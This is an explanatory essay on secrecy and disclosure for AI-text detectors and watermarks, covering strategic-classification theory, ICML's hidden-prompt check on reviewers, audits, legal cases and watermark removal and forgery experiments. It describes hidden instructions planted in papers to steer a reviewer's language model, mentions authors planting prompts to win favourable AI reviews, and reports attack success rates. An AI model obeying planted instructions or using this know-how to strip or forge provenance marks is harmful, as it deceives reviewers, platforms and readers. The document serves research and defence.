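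Cryptographers have long designed systems on the assumption that the method will become public. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not require secrecy and should cause no harm if the enemy obtained it. Under the modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should stay safe when everything about it except the key is public. A key is short and random, so its owner can keep it among a few people and, if it leaks, replace it much more easily than the whole design.

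A watermark's design can be public while its detection key stays secret. *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (2026) describes a watermark whose only secret is a random seed that determines its word lists, so a forger has to work out those lists from watermarked text. But access to a watermark detector also reveals information that can help people remove or forge the mark, according to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025). *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) notes that most providers keep their detectors secret.

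A style-based detector has no equivalent of a key. Its weights and threshold may be secret, but the weights summarise real differences between human and AI writing. Anybody with enough text of both kinds can look for the same differences, as Graphite did when it compared articles by people and models. The owner also cannot replace the secret at will. Retraining produces new weights, but they will describe much the same differences until the AI models that write the text change. The threshold is a single number and easier to change, but moving it far makes the error rates unacceptable. The owner could pick a random subset of features for each text, which would be a little like a key, but the detector would then ignore some of the evidence each time.

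Secrecy can still be useful when a detector fails Kerckhoffs's test. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) distinguishes between relying on obscurity as the main protection, contrary to Kerckhoffs's principle, and using it as one measure among many. Hiding a style-based detector's weights may delay people who want to evade it, but its makers should expect them to succeed eventually.

### The price of opacity

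Secrecy also affects people whom the detector should clear. If they don't know the real rule, they respond to a guess. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the effect on accuracy the price of opacity:

price of opacity = error when people respond to a guessed rule − error when they respond to the real one

Suppose a detector flags scores above 50, and honest writers can lower their scores by up to 5 points. If they know the rule, those who start between 50 and 55 can avoid being flagged. If they believe the limit is 52, a writer at 51 changes nothing, and a writer at 54 lowers the score only to 52. The detector flags both, along with everyone else who started between 50 and 55.

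The real rule and the guess give different verdicts only for scores between 50 and 52, yet the mistake changes the verdict for people who start as high as 55. Ghalme and colleagues show that this can happen in general, so even a small error in the guess can have a large effect if many people are close enough to the limit to try to cross it. Guessing too low also does harm. If people think the limit is 48, those who start between 53 and 55 will give up because they think they cannot reach it.

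The harm depends on who wrote the texts in the affected range. Suppose people wrote 900 of 1,000 texts, AI wrote the other 100, and AI users can also lower their scores by 5. In the range from 50 to 55 there are 27 human texts and 12 AI texts. Above 55 there are 9 human texts and 80 AI texts, and the rest score 50 or less.

| | Everybody knows the limit is 50 | Everybody believes it is 52 |
|---|---|---|
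| Honest texts flagged | 9 | 36 |
| AI texts missed | 20 | 8 |
| Total errors | 29 (2.9%) | 44 (4.4%) |

The price of opacity is 4.4% − 2.9%, or 1.5 percentage points. If the range contained 12 honest texts and 27 AI texts instead, the price of opacity would be −1.5 points, meaning that hiding the limit would make the detector more accurate. But the hidden limit would still lead to 12 more false accusations than the published one. The definition treats a false accusation and a missed AI text as equally bad, so the price of opacity can be negative even when hiding the limit leads to more false accusations than a university would accept.

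In experiments on a large set of loan requests, Ghalme and colleagues found that hiding a classifier's rule could make it much less accurate and disproportionately harmed people with few social connections. People in the experiment learned the rule from other applicants' results, and those with few contacts had fewer results to learn from.

The comparison is limited because the owner uses the same rule whether it is published or hidden. Ghalme and colleagues study an "optimistic" firm that designs its rule for people who know it and then keeps it secret. An owner who expects secrecy to stop people adapting would choose a different limit, and Ghalme and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden rule can sometimes beat the best published one. They also show that an owner who can predict what people will guess can design the rule around those guesses. But an owner who hides the rule usually doesn't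 know what people believe about it.

### The price of transparency

An earlier measure seems to show that publishing is what costs accuracy. Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016), in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, compare two versions of a game in which an owner sorts people into groups using information that they supply:

price of transparency = owner's cost when the rule is public / owner's cost when it is hidden

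The owner wants to keep the average squared error low. People want the owner to overrate or underrate them by some amount, and when the method is public, they slant the information they give to match. Suppose this bias varies as much as the quality the owner wants to measure and is unrelated to it. For a division into two groups, the formula then shows that publishing the method makes the average squared error about 1.5 times as large as keeping it hidden.

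However, the hidden version assumes that everybody tells the truth. An owner with truthful information can always do at least as well as one with distorted information, so the ratio can never be less than 1 and publishing can never do better than hiding. Akyol and colleagues therefore calculated the loss from gaming, which equals the loss from publishing only if secrecy stops all gaming. Ghalme and colleagues' model assumes that it does not.

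Owners can also describe a detection rule vaguely instead of fully publishing or hiding it. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) studies an owner who decides how vague to be, within limits set by a regulator, and examines when openness would benefit the owner.

### Judging people one after another

A detector usually stays in use for months, and its owner can change the rule during that time. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, model this as a long sequence of people, chosen one at a time by an adversary. If the owner's plan is predictable, the adversary can keep sending people whom the current rule gets wrong. The owner can counter this by drawing each rule at random.

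The number of mistakes then depends on when people learn which rule the owner has drawn. In one version of the model, they know only the odds when they decide how to change their features, and the owner's extra mistakes, compared with the best single rule, can grow in proportion to the number of people judged. In the other version, the owner draws the rule and shows it to the person before they decide, and the extra mistakes per person shrink towards zero. The owner therefore does better by hiding the draw from whoever chooses the next case and revealing it to the person being judged. Somebody running a thousand spam accounts decides both which text to submit next and how to change it, so it is unclear from this result whether the owner should hide the draw from spammers.

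*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) considers people who never see the current rule and respond to an average of past ones, as applicants might when they study previous years' admission cut-offs. Hiding the current rule can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ is between 0 and 1 and measures how slowly people forget old rules. When γ is 0.9, the multiplier is 10. In other conditions, the multiplier is the largest number of different starting points from which people can end up looking the same.

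These are worst-case results for an owner who doesn't randomise, and they rest on two assumptions that fit AI detection poorly. The first is that some available rule classifies everybody correctly even after they have responded to it. No such rule exists if AI users can easily make their text look human. The second is that the owner learns the truth after each decision, but a teacher who clears an essay rarely finds out who wrote it.

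### Honest writers and determined evaders

The price of opacity assumes that people see a few verdicts, form a guess and make the smallest change they think will do. This is a fair picture of an honest writer who has heard about false flags, has no wish to rewrite everything and knows one or two people who were accused. (Many honest writers will not adapt at all, and a published limit would not help them.)

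A determined evader can aim well below the detector's limit, because a model can make a large rewrite with little more effort than a small one. For example, an AI user who can lower a score by 20 points and aims for 40 will escape from any starting score up to 60, whether they believe the limit is 50 or 52. Keeping the limit secret therefore mostly hurts honest writers whose scores are near it. Hiding which features the detector uses hinders an evader more, but only if the evader cannot work them out by collecting verdicts.

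Akyol and colleagues assume that secrecy keeps people truthful. This assumption best fits people who don't know that anyone is checking, so secrecy should give the most protection when people don't expect a check and don't see its results until it is over.

### The hidden check at ICML 2026

In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tried a check of this kind on its paper reviewers. It assigned each reviewer to one of two policies. The strict policy banned all use of language models, and the permissive one allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish reviews. ICML assigned the strict policy only to reviewers who had agreed to it.

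The organisers describe the check in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). They hid instructions in each submitted paper's file so that a language model would read them but a person would not normally see them. The instructions told the model to include two phrases in its review, drawn at random for that paper from a list of 170,000. If both phrases appeared in a review, somebody had very probably given the paper to a language model and copied from its answer.

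The check caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers under the strict policy. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing in return for having submitted papers, and the conference rejected 497 papers as a result and deleted the flagged reviews. The organisers said they acted because the reviewers had used a language model after agreeing not to, and stressed that they were not judging the quality of the reviews or anyone's intentions.

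They put the chance of wrongly flagging even one of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the strict policy at 1 in 10,000. No style-based detector can offer a guarantee like this. The reasoning comes from Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*. If an honest review happens to contain k of the W phrases on the list, the chance that a randomly drawn phrase is among them is

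k / W

This holds however the reviewer writes, because the phrase is drawn independently of the review. Suppose every honest review contained ten of the 170,000 phrases. With one phrase per paper, each review would have a 10 in 170,000 chance of being wrongly flagged, so the check would wrongly flag about three of the 53,000 reviews. With two phrases, the chance would be roughly the square of that, and the expected number of wrong flags would fall to about 0.0002.

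Rao and colleagues contrast this with style-based checks, which can wrongly accuse the same reviewer every time. Their method produced no false positives on more than ten thousand reviews. The calculation doesn't account for a reviewer who notices the hidden text and mentions it, so the ICML organisers read every flagged review themselves.

The detection rate is much less impressive. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, surveyed the conference's reviewers anonymously and ran Pangram on some of the reviews. The last row of the table covers reviewers whom the organisers randomly assigned to a policy.

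| | Strict policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that the hidden check flagged | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Surveyed reviewers who said they had used a language model | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviews that Pangram classed as human-written | 48.2% | 35.4% |

The survey excluded the people whom the conference had caught, so the 22.5% consists of reviewers who broke the rule and weren't caught. It isn't a miss rate, though, because some of them may have used a model only to understand the paper or tidy their own sentences, which the check wasn't meant to catch. Pangram's figures have the opposite problem, since it flags much text that AI has only polished. Even so, the check clearly caught only a small part of the forbidden use. Agarwal and colleagues themselves say it may find only "the most egregious and careless uses", where a reviewer pastes in a model's output.

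### What disclosure did to the check

Agarwal and colleagues say that the check is not difficult to get around, especially if people know about it, and that it was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. It still caught 795 reviews, so publishing a method evidently doesn't make everybody adapt to it. Nobody knows how many more reviews the check would have caught if it had stayed secret.

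The randomly drawn phrases resemble a key, since the organisers can choose new ones for every paper. But they do not satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle, because the reviewer's file contains the secret, and somebody who knows the design can look for it there. Disclosure therefore makes the check less able to catch people, but an honest reviewer is no more likely to be flagged by chance, as long as the organisers draw the phrases at random.

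NeurIPS, another large AI conference, used hidden instructions later in 2026, after ICML's announcement. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that several reviewers noticed them and complained on social media. The organisers declined to discuss details, saying this would make the check less effective, although reviewers were already discussing the instructions on Reddit. Without figures for how many reviews NeurIPS caught, it is impossible to tell how much ICML's disclosure had weakened the check.

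According to The Transmitter, the phrases at NeurIPS included fairly ordinary ways of describing a paper, and one reviewer found the same instructions in all four papers she had received. If every paper used the same phrases, ICML's calculation would not apply, because a person who naturally writes that way would match in every review. The organisers have not said how they chose the phrases.

Secrecy also put innocent authors at risk. Sören Auer, a computer scientist reviewing for NeurIPS, found hidden instructions in a paper and at first rejected it, because he thought the authors had planted them to get a favourable review from an AI, as other authors have done. He withdrew the rejection after finding similar text in a second paper and reading the discussion on Reddit. The NeurIPS committee asked reviewers who reported the hidden text not to penalise the papers, but it could not reach reviewers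 who blamed the authors without reporting it. Auer also objects that a trap treats reviewers as suspects and damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, says researchers there supported it overwhelmingly.

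## What outsiders can check when a detector is secret

ICML's organisers published how their hidden check worked, so anyone can recalculate how often it is expected to wrongly flag a reviewer. Companies that sell detectors disclose much less, and the details they release determine what a flagged writer, a university or a regulator can still check.

### Five things a maker can disclose

| What the maker discloses | What outsiders can check | What it gives people who want to avoid detection |
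|---|---|---|
| The method, in outline | Whether the approach suits the text in question | A general idea of what to change |
| The model itself | Its errors on any collection of texts, and any shortcuts it has learned | Unlimited private scoring, and a target to train a generator against |
| The threshold | How close a text came to the opposite verdict | How far a score has to fall |
| Error rates for named groups and genres | How much a flag on this kind of text is worth | Which kinds of text the detector misses most often |
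| The reasons for one verdict | Whether the detector reacted to something innocent, such as a quotation | Which passages to change |

A detector's maker can easily publish an outline of its method, but outsiders cannot verify it. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool* explains that the tool looks for highly predictable language. It says the training data included about two decades of academic writing from Turnitin's archive, and that Turnitin took care to represent second-language learners. Students who write in a second language can learn from this that Turnitin considered them, but not how often the tool wrongly flags their work.

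Outsiders can also misunderstand how a detector works and still measure its error rates correctly. Epoch AI describes GPTZero as relying on perplexity and how much perplexity varies across a text, although GPTZero moved to a trained classifier in 2023. This mistake doesn't affect the error rates Epoch AI reports for GPTZero, because calculating them required only the detector's verdicts.

Hiding the threshold protects little if the detector shows its scores. Anyone can estimate the threshold, because it lies between the highest score the detector clears and the lowest score it flags.

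Publishing a secret detector's error rates by group and genre seems to be the best compromise. Flagged writers can use the rates to judge how far to trust the flag, while someone who learns that the detector misses a quarter of imitated scientific prose still doesn't know how to change a particular text to avoid detection.

Makers have good reasons to withhold the model, since rivals could copy it and evaders could train against it. In a statement quoted in Luckhurst's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*, Turnitin says it withholds its lowest scores to minimise unfounded accusations. It also says it tests the tool to keep false positives under 1% and accepts that it will miss some AI text as a result. None of these reasons justifies withholding error rates for particular groups. An overall rate under 1% could hide a much higher rate for a small group of students.

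### Measuring errors through queries

To measure a closed detector's error rates from its verdicts, an auditor needs human texts written before capable language models existed and AI texts of the same kinds. The auditor runs all the texts through one version of the detector, counts the errors separately for each genre and group of writers, and calculates a margin of error for each rate.

In its June 2026 test, Epoch AI removed titles and headings so that the detectors could not rely on formatting. GPT-5.5 wrote about one and a half times the requested length, so Epoch AI shortened its passages, which left them ending mid-thought. Epoch AI then removed the last sentences of other passages too, so that abrupt endings would not give GPT-5.5 away. Originality.AI offered no automated access at the subscription level Epoch AI used, so the testers uploaded the passages through its website and rescored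 two by hand after they failed.

The uncertainty is easy to calculate. Originality.AI wrongly flagged 16 of 165 human fiction passages, or 9.7%. If the passages are independent, the standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.097 × 0.903 / 165) ≈ 2.3 percentage points

The 95% range extends about two standard errors each way, from roughly 5% to 14%. (This approximation fails when there are very few errors.) But each author supplied five passages. If m is the number of passages per author and ρ is the correlation between the detector's results on two passages by the same author, the sample is worth only

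n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent passages. A correlation of 0.25 would cut the 165 passages to the equivalent of about 83 and widen the range to between 3% and 16%. An audit that reports "10%" without a range hides most of this.

### Garland's audit by student group

Garland proposes that every university run an audit of this kind before it uses a detector:

1. Collect essays confirmed as human-written and sort them by first language, degree programme, year of study and type of task.
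2. Run the detector on each group's essays and record the false-positive rate.
3. Report that rate beside the detection rate on AI-written answers to the same type of task.
4. Repeat the test for every type of task.
5. Set thresholds separately for each combination of group and task, and restrict the detector to the combinations where it passes.

Garland expects more false flags on constrained tasks, such as a 500-word summary of an article, than on personal reflections, because a tight format makes students' answers more like AI answers. The same detector could then be acceptable for one assignment and unacceptable for another in the same course. The audit would show this without estimating the total variation distance that Garland's bounds depend on.

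Garland calls the audit feasible with existing resources, but it would need many essays. An auditor needs about 2,300 essays from each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a false-positive rate of 2% from one of 1% at the usual 5% significance level. Two language groups, five degree programmes and four types of task make 40 combinations, which would require 92,000 essays.

Smaller samples can produce false alarms. If the true rate is 1% in all 40 combinations and each is tested with 100 essays, there is about an even chance that at least one will show a rate of 4% or more. A university would do better to choose a few groups in advance and test enough essays from each.

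The last step, setting thresholds by first language, is also harder to defend than the others because a university would accuse one student and clear another who had the same score. The university could not set thresholds at all if the detector returned only verdicts, without scores. Limiting the detector to certain types of task avoids both problems.

### What such audits miss

An audit's results apply only to the version tested, and Epoch AI warns that makers can update detectors without notice. An auditor could resubmit the same texts every week, and a changed score would reveal an update. Unchanged scores would prove less, because an update might affect only other kinds of text. The maker also receives every text the auditor submits. If it adds these to its training data, labelled as human, the detector will do better on the auditor's texts than on anyone else's.

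A university that audits Turnitin is particularly at risk of testing the detector on texts it was trained on. The obvious test texts are essays the university's students wrote before ChatGPT, but if the students submitted them through Turnitin, the essays may be in the archive that supplied the training data. Handwritten exam answers would avoid this overlap, but people write differently in exams than in coursework, so the answers may be less like the texts the detector will check.

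A test on older essays may also understate today's false-positive rate, because some evidence suggests that people have started to write more like AI since 2022.

### Workado's 98% claim

In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case against Workado, formerly called Content at Scale AI. The case shows that an advertised accuracy figure can mean little. Workado advertised its text detector as 98.3% accurate and said it had trained the detector on blog posts, Wikipedia entries, essays and other material.

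According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado used a public model without doing any training of its own. Students in Norway had built the model for an undergraduate thesis, using equal numbers of human research abstracts and abstracts written by ChatGPT. Workado took the 98.3% from the students' results on academic text and never tested the model on the marketing copy that its customers typically submitted. The students had also published results for a mix of human and AI non-academic text, on which their best accuracy was 74.5% and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI text.

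When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it gave the product's accuracy on general-purpose content as 53%, and an official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". The 53% is the detection rate, the share of AI texts that the model flagged, rather than its accuracy. If both of the students' figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model wrongly flagged 4.2% of the human texts. A flag would then multiply the odds that a text was AI-written by about 13, whereas a coin toss would leave them unchanged. Workado's claim was still far from the truth, but the coin-toss comparison is unfair to the students' model.

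The test results were public, so Workado's customers could have discovered the gap if they had known which model they were paying for. The detector coloured sentences red, orange or green to explain its verdicts, and users were advised to change the structure and wording of the orange ones. Workado also offered a paraphrasing tool. It advertised false positives as a strength, promising that the detector would flag human writing that "sounds robotic".

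The FTC's *Decision and Order* became final on 21 August 2025. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. For 20 years, its claims about how well any product detects AI text or images must not be misleading, and it must have competent and reliable evidence for them when it makes them. It must also keep several kinds of records, most of which an outside auditor lacks: its test data and protocols, any results that contradict its claims, and records of how it avoided overlap between training and test data and why the test data suited the expected uses.

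The order also requires Workado to email its subscribers about the settlement and to report on its compliance for several years. Each violation could cost the company up to $53,088. The FTC approved the order 3-0.

But the public cannot see the records. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), an analysis of the proposed order, described a requirement that Workado post a statement of the evidence on its website within a day of making a claim, but the final order has no such requirement. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, and one also wanted Workado to publish the detector's efficacy on its website. The FTC declined, saying the order already offered enough protection. The order binds only Workado, and it doesn't stop the company from selling a poor detector if the company makes no false claims about it.

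### Contesting a score

A writer accused because of a secret detector's score cannot examine how the detector works. They can still ask the institution what it knows about the detector's errors on similar texts, and whether it has considered the evidence in their favour.

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for higher education in England and Wales, puts the burden of proof on the university. Its *Complaints relating to AI and academic misconduct* also says that students should receive all relevant evidence, including detector reports, and that decision-makers should understand the software's strengths and limits.

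The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) applies these principles to an international student whose assignment Turnitin had flagged. The university questioned the student in an oral examination and then found that they had used AI and had colluded with somebody else. The OIA accepted the finding of collusion but not the handling of the AI charge, for four reasons:

- The university had not shown what evidence led the panel to conclude that the student had misused AI, which may have made it harder to appeal.
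- The panel treated the student as having admitted to translating and paraphrasing with AI, when the transcript showed only that they had looked up synonyms on Google.
- The university had not considered notes and drafts, although its own procedures said it would ask for them.
- It had not considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native writers.

The OIA told the university to reconsider the case from the beginning. On the last point, *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) says a substantial body of research shows the detector may be less reliable for such writers. That overstates the current evidence, since Isley and colleagues found no such gap in recent versions of GPTZero and Pangram. But they didn't test Turnitin, and the OIA objected that the university had never asked whether its detector was less reliable for these writers.

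In January 2026 a New York court annulled a finding against an autistic first-year student whose essay Turnitin had scored as 100% AI-generated. The ruling, published by FindLaw as *Newby v. Adelphi University*, held that a later email from the professor who reported the student undermined the accusation. In it, the professor said he had expected the university to reach its own decision and advised the student to object again. The court also faulted the university for denying the student an adviser, letting the officer who issued the decision handle the appeal, and ignoring results from two other detectors that rated the essay as human.

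Those two results were not strong evidence of innocence, since the student's parents had obtained them and some detectors miss much AI text. The court required only that the university consider the results. It didn't rule on who wrote the essay or how accurate Turnitin is. Both decisions put pressure on universities to give reasons, but neither the court nor the OIA decided whether a university may rely on a detector whose method is secret, so the decisions don't press Turnitin to disclose its model.

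A writer's past work can be useful evidence. In another case in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* series, an autistic student pointed out that the software had flagged an earlier essay, which the university had then accepted as the student's own work. The OIA upheld the complaint because the university had not properly considered the student's points and evidence or shared all the essays it used for comparison. The university then reconsidered the case and found no misconduct.

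A writer with access to the same version of a detector could also test it on their own old work. Suppose that a detector with a 90% detection rate flags 6 of a student's 20 essays from before ChatGPT. Its false-positive rate for that student is then around 30%, so a new flag only triples the odds of AI use. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a flag would multiply those odds by 90. If the detector flagged none of the 20 essays, its false-positive rate for that student could still be as high as 14%.

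Accusations are harder to defeat when they rest on evidence that both sides can examine. The Decoder's *US court ruling backs schools' right to penalize students for AI cheating* describes a Massachusetts case in which Turnitin had flagged a history assignment that also cited nonexistent books, and the court backed the school. According to Schwarz (2026), in *KI in Prüfungen*, a Hamburg court accepted a teacher's comparison between an eighth-grader's polished reading diary and the same pupil's error-filled class test on the same topic. A pupil can dispute such a comparison, for example by explaining that they had more time at home.

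Schwarz also quotes the German test for prima facie evidence of cheating. General experience must link the known facts to cheating, and nothing may make another explanation seriously possible. If the examining body cannot meet this test or prove cheating in another way, it loses the case. The rulings that set out the test concerned exam answers that closely matched the examiners' model solution. A detector score would probably meet the test only if somebody could show how rarely the detector flags similar human work. To show that, the examining body needs the detector's error rates but not access to the detector itself.

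American courts give universities more discretion. A Minnesota appeal court upheld a student's expulsion for AI cheating after finding that the decision was neither arbitrary nor a substantial departure from accepted academic norms, Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reports. Some universities set themselves a stricter standard. Australian Catholic University said that in 2024 it immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence, according to RNZ (2025).

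## Releasing part of a detector

A style-based detector is hard to release in part, because anyone who has the model can score unlimited texts in private. By contrast, a watermark's operator can answer queries about the mark, return detailed scores, or publish part of the detection key. Most companies do none of this for text, because they expect outsiders to use a released detector to strip the mark from AI text (removal) or add it to text the model did not write (forgery).

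### How much each kind of access helps an attacker

In October 2026, *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* reported the first systematic measurements of that risk. Georgios Milis and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, had an open model write watermarked answers (about 360 tokens on average) to 1,000 questions from Reddit. They tried to remove the watermarks from these answers and to forge watermarks on 1,000 human answers (220 tokens on average) from the same collection. They set the detector's threshold to flag 0.1% of unwatermarked texts.

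They tested two kinds of watermark, each with one key and with two, so the ranges in the table cover four watermarks. The green-list scheme gives some words a small bonus. The scheme Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022 leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged on average and uses the key only to make the random choice among likely words. In this first experiment, the detector used every key.

| What the attacker gets from the detector | Marks removed by rephrasing | Marks removed by changing 10% of the words | Marks forged by rephrasing | Marks forged by changing 10% of the words |
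|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–95% | 1.5–34% | 0–0.4% | 0.1–0.2% |
| A yes or a no | 81–99% | 1.6–40% | 0.3–1.1% | 0.1–0.5% |
| A score for every word | 99.5–100% | 16–99% | 6–79% | 1–56% |

Most marks did not survive rephrasing even when the attacker had no detector, so keeping the detector secret protects them less than defenders of secrecy assume. Milis and colleagues conclude that a detector's yes-or-no answers add little. That is fair if we count the marks removed, but the answers also cut the share of marks that survived rephrasing by 37% to 77%, depending on the watermark. However, an attacker without a detector can rephrase more heavily, which removed 98% of the marks for one of the watermarks. The main benefit of a yes-or-no answer is that it shows the attacker when to stop, so the text can stay slightly closer to the original.

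Forgery, by contrast, hardly ever worked unless the detector returned word-level scores. With yes-or-no answers, the success rate stayed near chance. The operator would still have to limit queries, because at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about one unmarked text in 1,000 is detected as watermarked by chance, and someone with unlimited tries would find one. Milis and colleagues also suggest answering at random when a score falls close to the threshold. This would make the threshold harder for attackers to locate, but honest users with borderline texts would get a meaningless answer.

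A detector could also return a p-value for the whole text, which is the chance that unmarked text would score at least as high. Scientists would find this more useful than a simple yes, but it is nearly as risky as releasing word-level scores, because small differences between p-values reveal roughly how much each word contributes to the score.

Outsiders can sometimes forge a watermark without the detector, by collecting a model's marked output and learning the watermark's pattern from it. In the researchers' tests, this worked on most texts when each token's mark depended on the two tokens before it, but on at most 3% when it depended on the previous three. The operator can reduce this risk through the watermark's design, regardless of how much of the detector it releases.

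### Splitting the key

Milis and colleagues then tested a way to publish half of the signal:

1. For each token, the model picks one of two keys at random and uses it to settle the choice of word.
2. The provider releases a detector that uses the first key and keeps the second key private.
3. Anyone can test a text with the public half. The provider tests it with both halves together.
4. The provider also compares the two halves' scores.

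In an untouched text, the public and private halves of the watermark should be about equally strong, because the key that marked each token was chosen at random. An attacker who uses the public detector as a guide can manipulate only the public score. A public score far above the private score therefore suggests forgery, and one far below it suggests removal.

To decide whether a gap is suspicious, the provider subtracts the private score from the public score for each token and adds up the differences. If nobody has tampered with the text, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The provider can therefore flip the signs at random many times and count how often the total is at least as large as the real one. If a four-token text has differences of +3, −2, +1 and −1, the total is 1, and 8 of the 16 possible sign patterns give 1 or more, so the gap could easily be due to chance.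 If the differences were +3, +2, +2 and +1, only one of the 16 patterns would reach the total of 8. Real texts have hundreds of tokens, and the researchers used 50,000 random patterns for each text. They treated a gap as tampering if no more than about one pattern in 1,000 gave a total at least as large as the real one.

The next table shows how often an attack got past both of the provider's tests. The last column covers attackers who knew about the comparison and tried to keep the gap small, and gives the best result from three settings.

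| Attack | No detector | Word-level scores from the public half | The same scores, allowing for the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | 81% | 63% | 99% |
| Removal by changing up to 20% of the words | 26% | 3% | 31% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | about 0% | 7% | 6% |
| Forgery by changing up to 20% of the words | about 0% | 19% | 45% |

Careless attackers were worse at removing the watermark with the detector than without it, because the gap exposed them, while careful attackers were better. The careful attackers' 45% success rate at forgery is the most serious limit on the method. Nearly all of their forgeries passed the public half of the detector, and 70% also passed the provider's test with both keys. The comparison then caught 36% of that 70%, so 45% of all the forgeries went undetected. A company that released word-level scores for half its watermark could therefore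 miss almost half of a skilled forger's fakes.

The results are much better if the public half answers only yes or no. The success rate of forgery then stays near chance, and the answers can mislead someone trying to remove the mark into stopping too early. In one test, attackers could change up to 20% of the words and stopped as soon as the public half reported no mark. They got past the public half 73% of the time, but only 4% of the texts got past the provider's combined test, which is more sensitive. Attackers who ignored the public half and changed the full 20% got 26% of texts past the provider's test.

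But a yes-or-no service serves only part of the purpose of a public detector, because Milis and colleagues want other platforms to be able to build the public half into their own detection systems. A platform that runs the test itself needs the public key, and anyone with that key can compute word-level scores. If the provider instead keeps the key on its own servers and answers queries, forgery is rare, but every platform depends on the provider. The paper measures both arrangements, and its reassuring results on forgery apply mostly when the provider keeps the key.

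The public also gets a weaker test. The public half missed 9.0% of untouched marked answers, compared with 1.7% for both halves together. The difference is larger for short texts. On the first 100 tokens of each answer, the public half detected 25% of the marks, compared with 58% for both halves together. Only the provider can compare the halves, so readers who rely on the public half have no protection against a forger who has word-level scores. Some versions of the attack got 99.9% of forgeries past the public half.

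The comparison also produces false positives. An unmarked text can fail either the watermark test or the tampering test, so about 0.2% of such texts are flagged instead of 0.1%. Half of these flags would wrongly indicate that a person who never used the model had removed its watermark. A provider can avoid the increase by making both tests stricter, which Milis and colleagues say reduces detection only slightly.

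The experiments used small open models, not the commercial systems that most people use. The method behaved similarly with two other text generators. In 17 languages, careless attackers who changed up to 20% of the words got an average of 20% of removals and 18% of forgeries past both tests. Each language had at most 72 texts, but the differences between languages were large. In Hindi, where the marks were already weak, 64% of removals succeeded.

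### Why a mark that anyone can verify is hard to build

The split key only helps the provider notice forgeries, whereas digital signatures prevent them. The owner signs a file with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, which doesn't help anyone create new signatures. However, the check normally fails if even one bit of the file changes.

Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, asked whether an image could carry a mark that only its owner can create, that anyone can verify, and that survives ordinary changes such as resizing. No existing method had all three properties. Anyone can verify signed C2PA metadata and only the signer can create it, but it is easily removed. Ordinary watermarks survive such changes, but their owners have to keep the detector secret.

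Their first design hides a signature in the picture itself. An image file stores each colour value as a number from 0 to 255. The design halves every value and rounds down, then signs the results. Both 200 and 201 become 100, so the choice between them can store one bit of the signature without affecting what was signed. No colour value changes by more than one step, which nobody can see. But JPEG compression would scramble the stored bits, and the signature would fail.

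The second design signs a description of the picture instead of its exact values:

1. A neural network turns the picture into an embedding, a short list of numbers that stays nearly the same when somebody resizes or compresses the picture.
2. The owner signs the embedding and hides both the embedding and the signature in the picture with a robust watermark.
3. Anyone who wants to check the picture extracts both, verifies the signature, and computes a new embedding from the picture to see whether it matches the signed one.

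Fairoze and colleagues proved that this works if the watermark and the embedding are both good enough. In particular, attackers must not be able to make a different picture whose embedding matches that of the signed one, because the genuine signature would then also be valid for the wrong picture. Current image models fail this condition, since attackers can make different pictures with matching embeddings. More capable models were somewhat more resistant, so the design may become practical, but the correlation between capability and resistance was weak.

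Text has much less room for a signature than a picture does. A signature needs a few hundred bits. A picture 1,024 pixels square has more than three million colour values, each of which can hide a bit, but a short essay may not have a few hundred places where the writer could freely choose a different word. According to Milis and colleagues, one existing method for text works only if an unbroken stretch of the original survives, and another is impractical for predictable text.

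Making a watermark robust also conflicts with using it to prove who wrote a text, because a robust watermark has to survive small edits, and a small edit can reverse what the text claims. If somebody adds "not" to a marked sentence about a drug's safety, or inserts a real person's name into a story, the watermark will probably survive, and the model will seem to have written the result. A signature on the exact words would expose the change, but it would also fail if somebody corrected a comma. So even a perfect public detector for a robust text watermark could not confirm that the model wrote any particular sentence.

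### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that machines can detect it. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Providers of systems already on the EU market had until 2 December to comply, according to *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026).

On 10 June the European Commission published a code of practice on how to comply. The code is voluntary, with one section for companies that provide AI systems and another for those that use them to publish content, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) reports that about 190 organisations had signed by August. Anthropic says its commitments under the code include giving certain organisations, such as regulators and fact-checkers, access to its watermark detector.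 It doesn't interpret the code as requiring a text detector that everybody can use.

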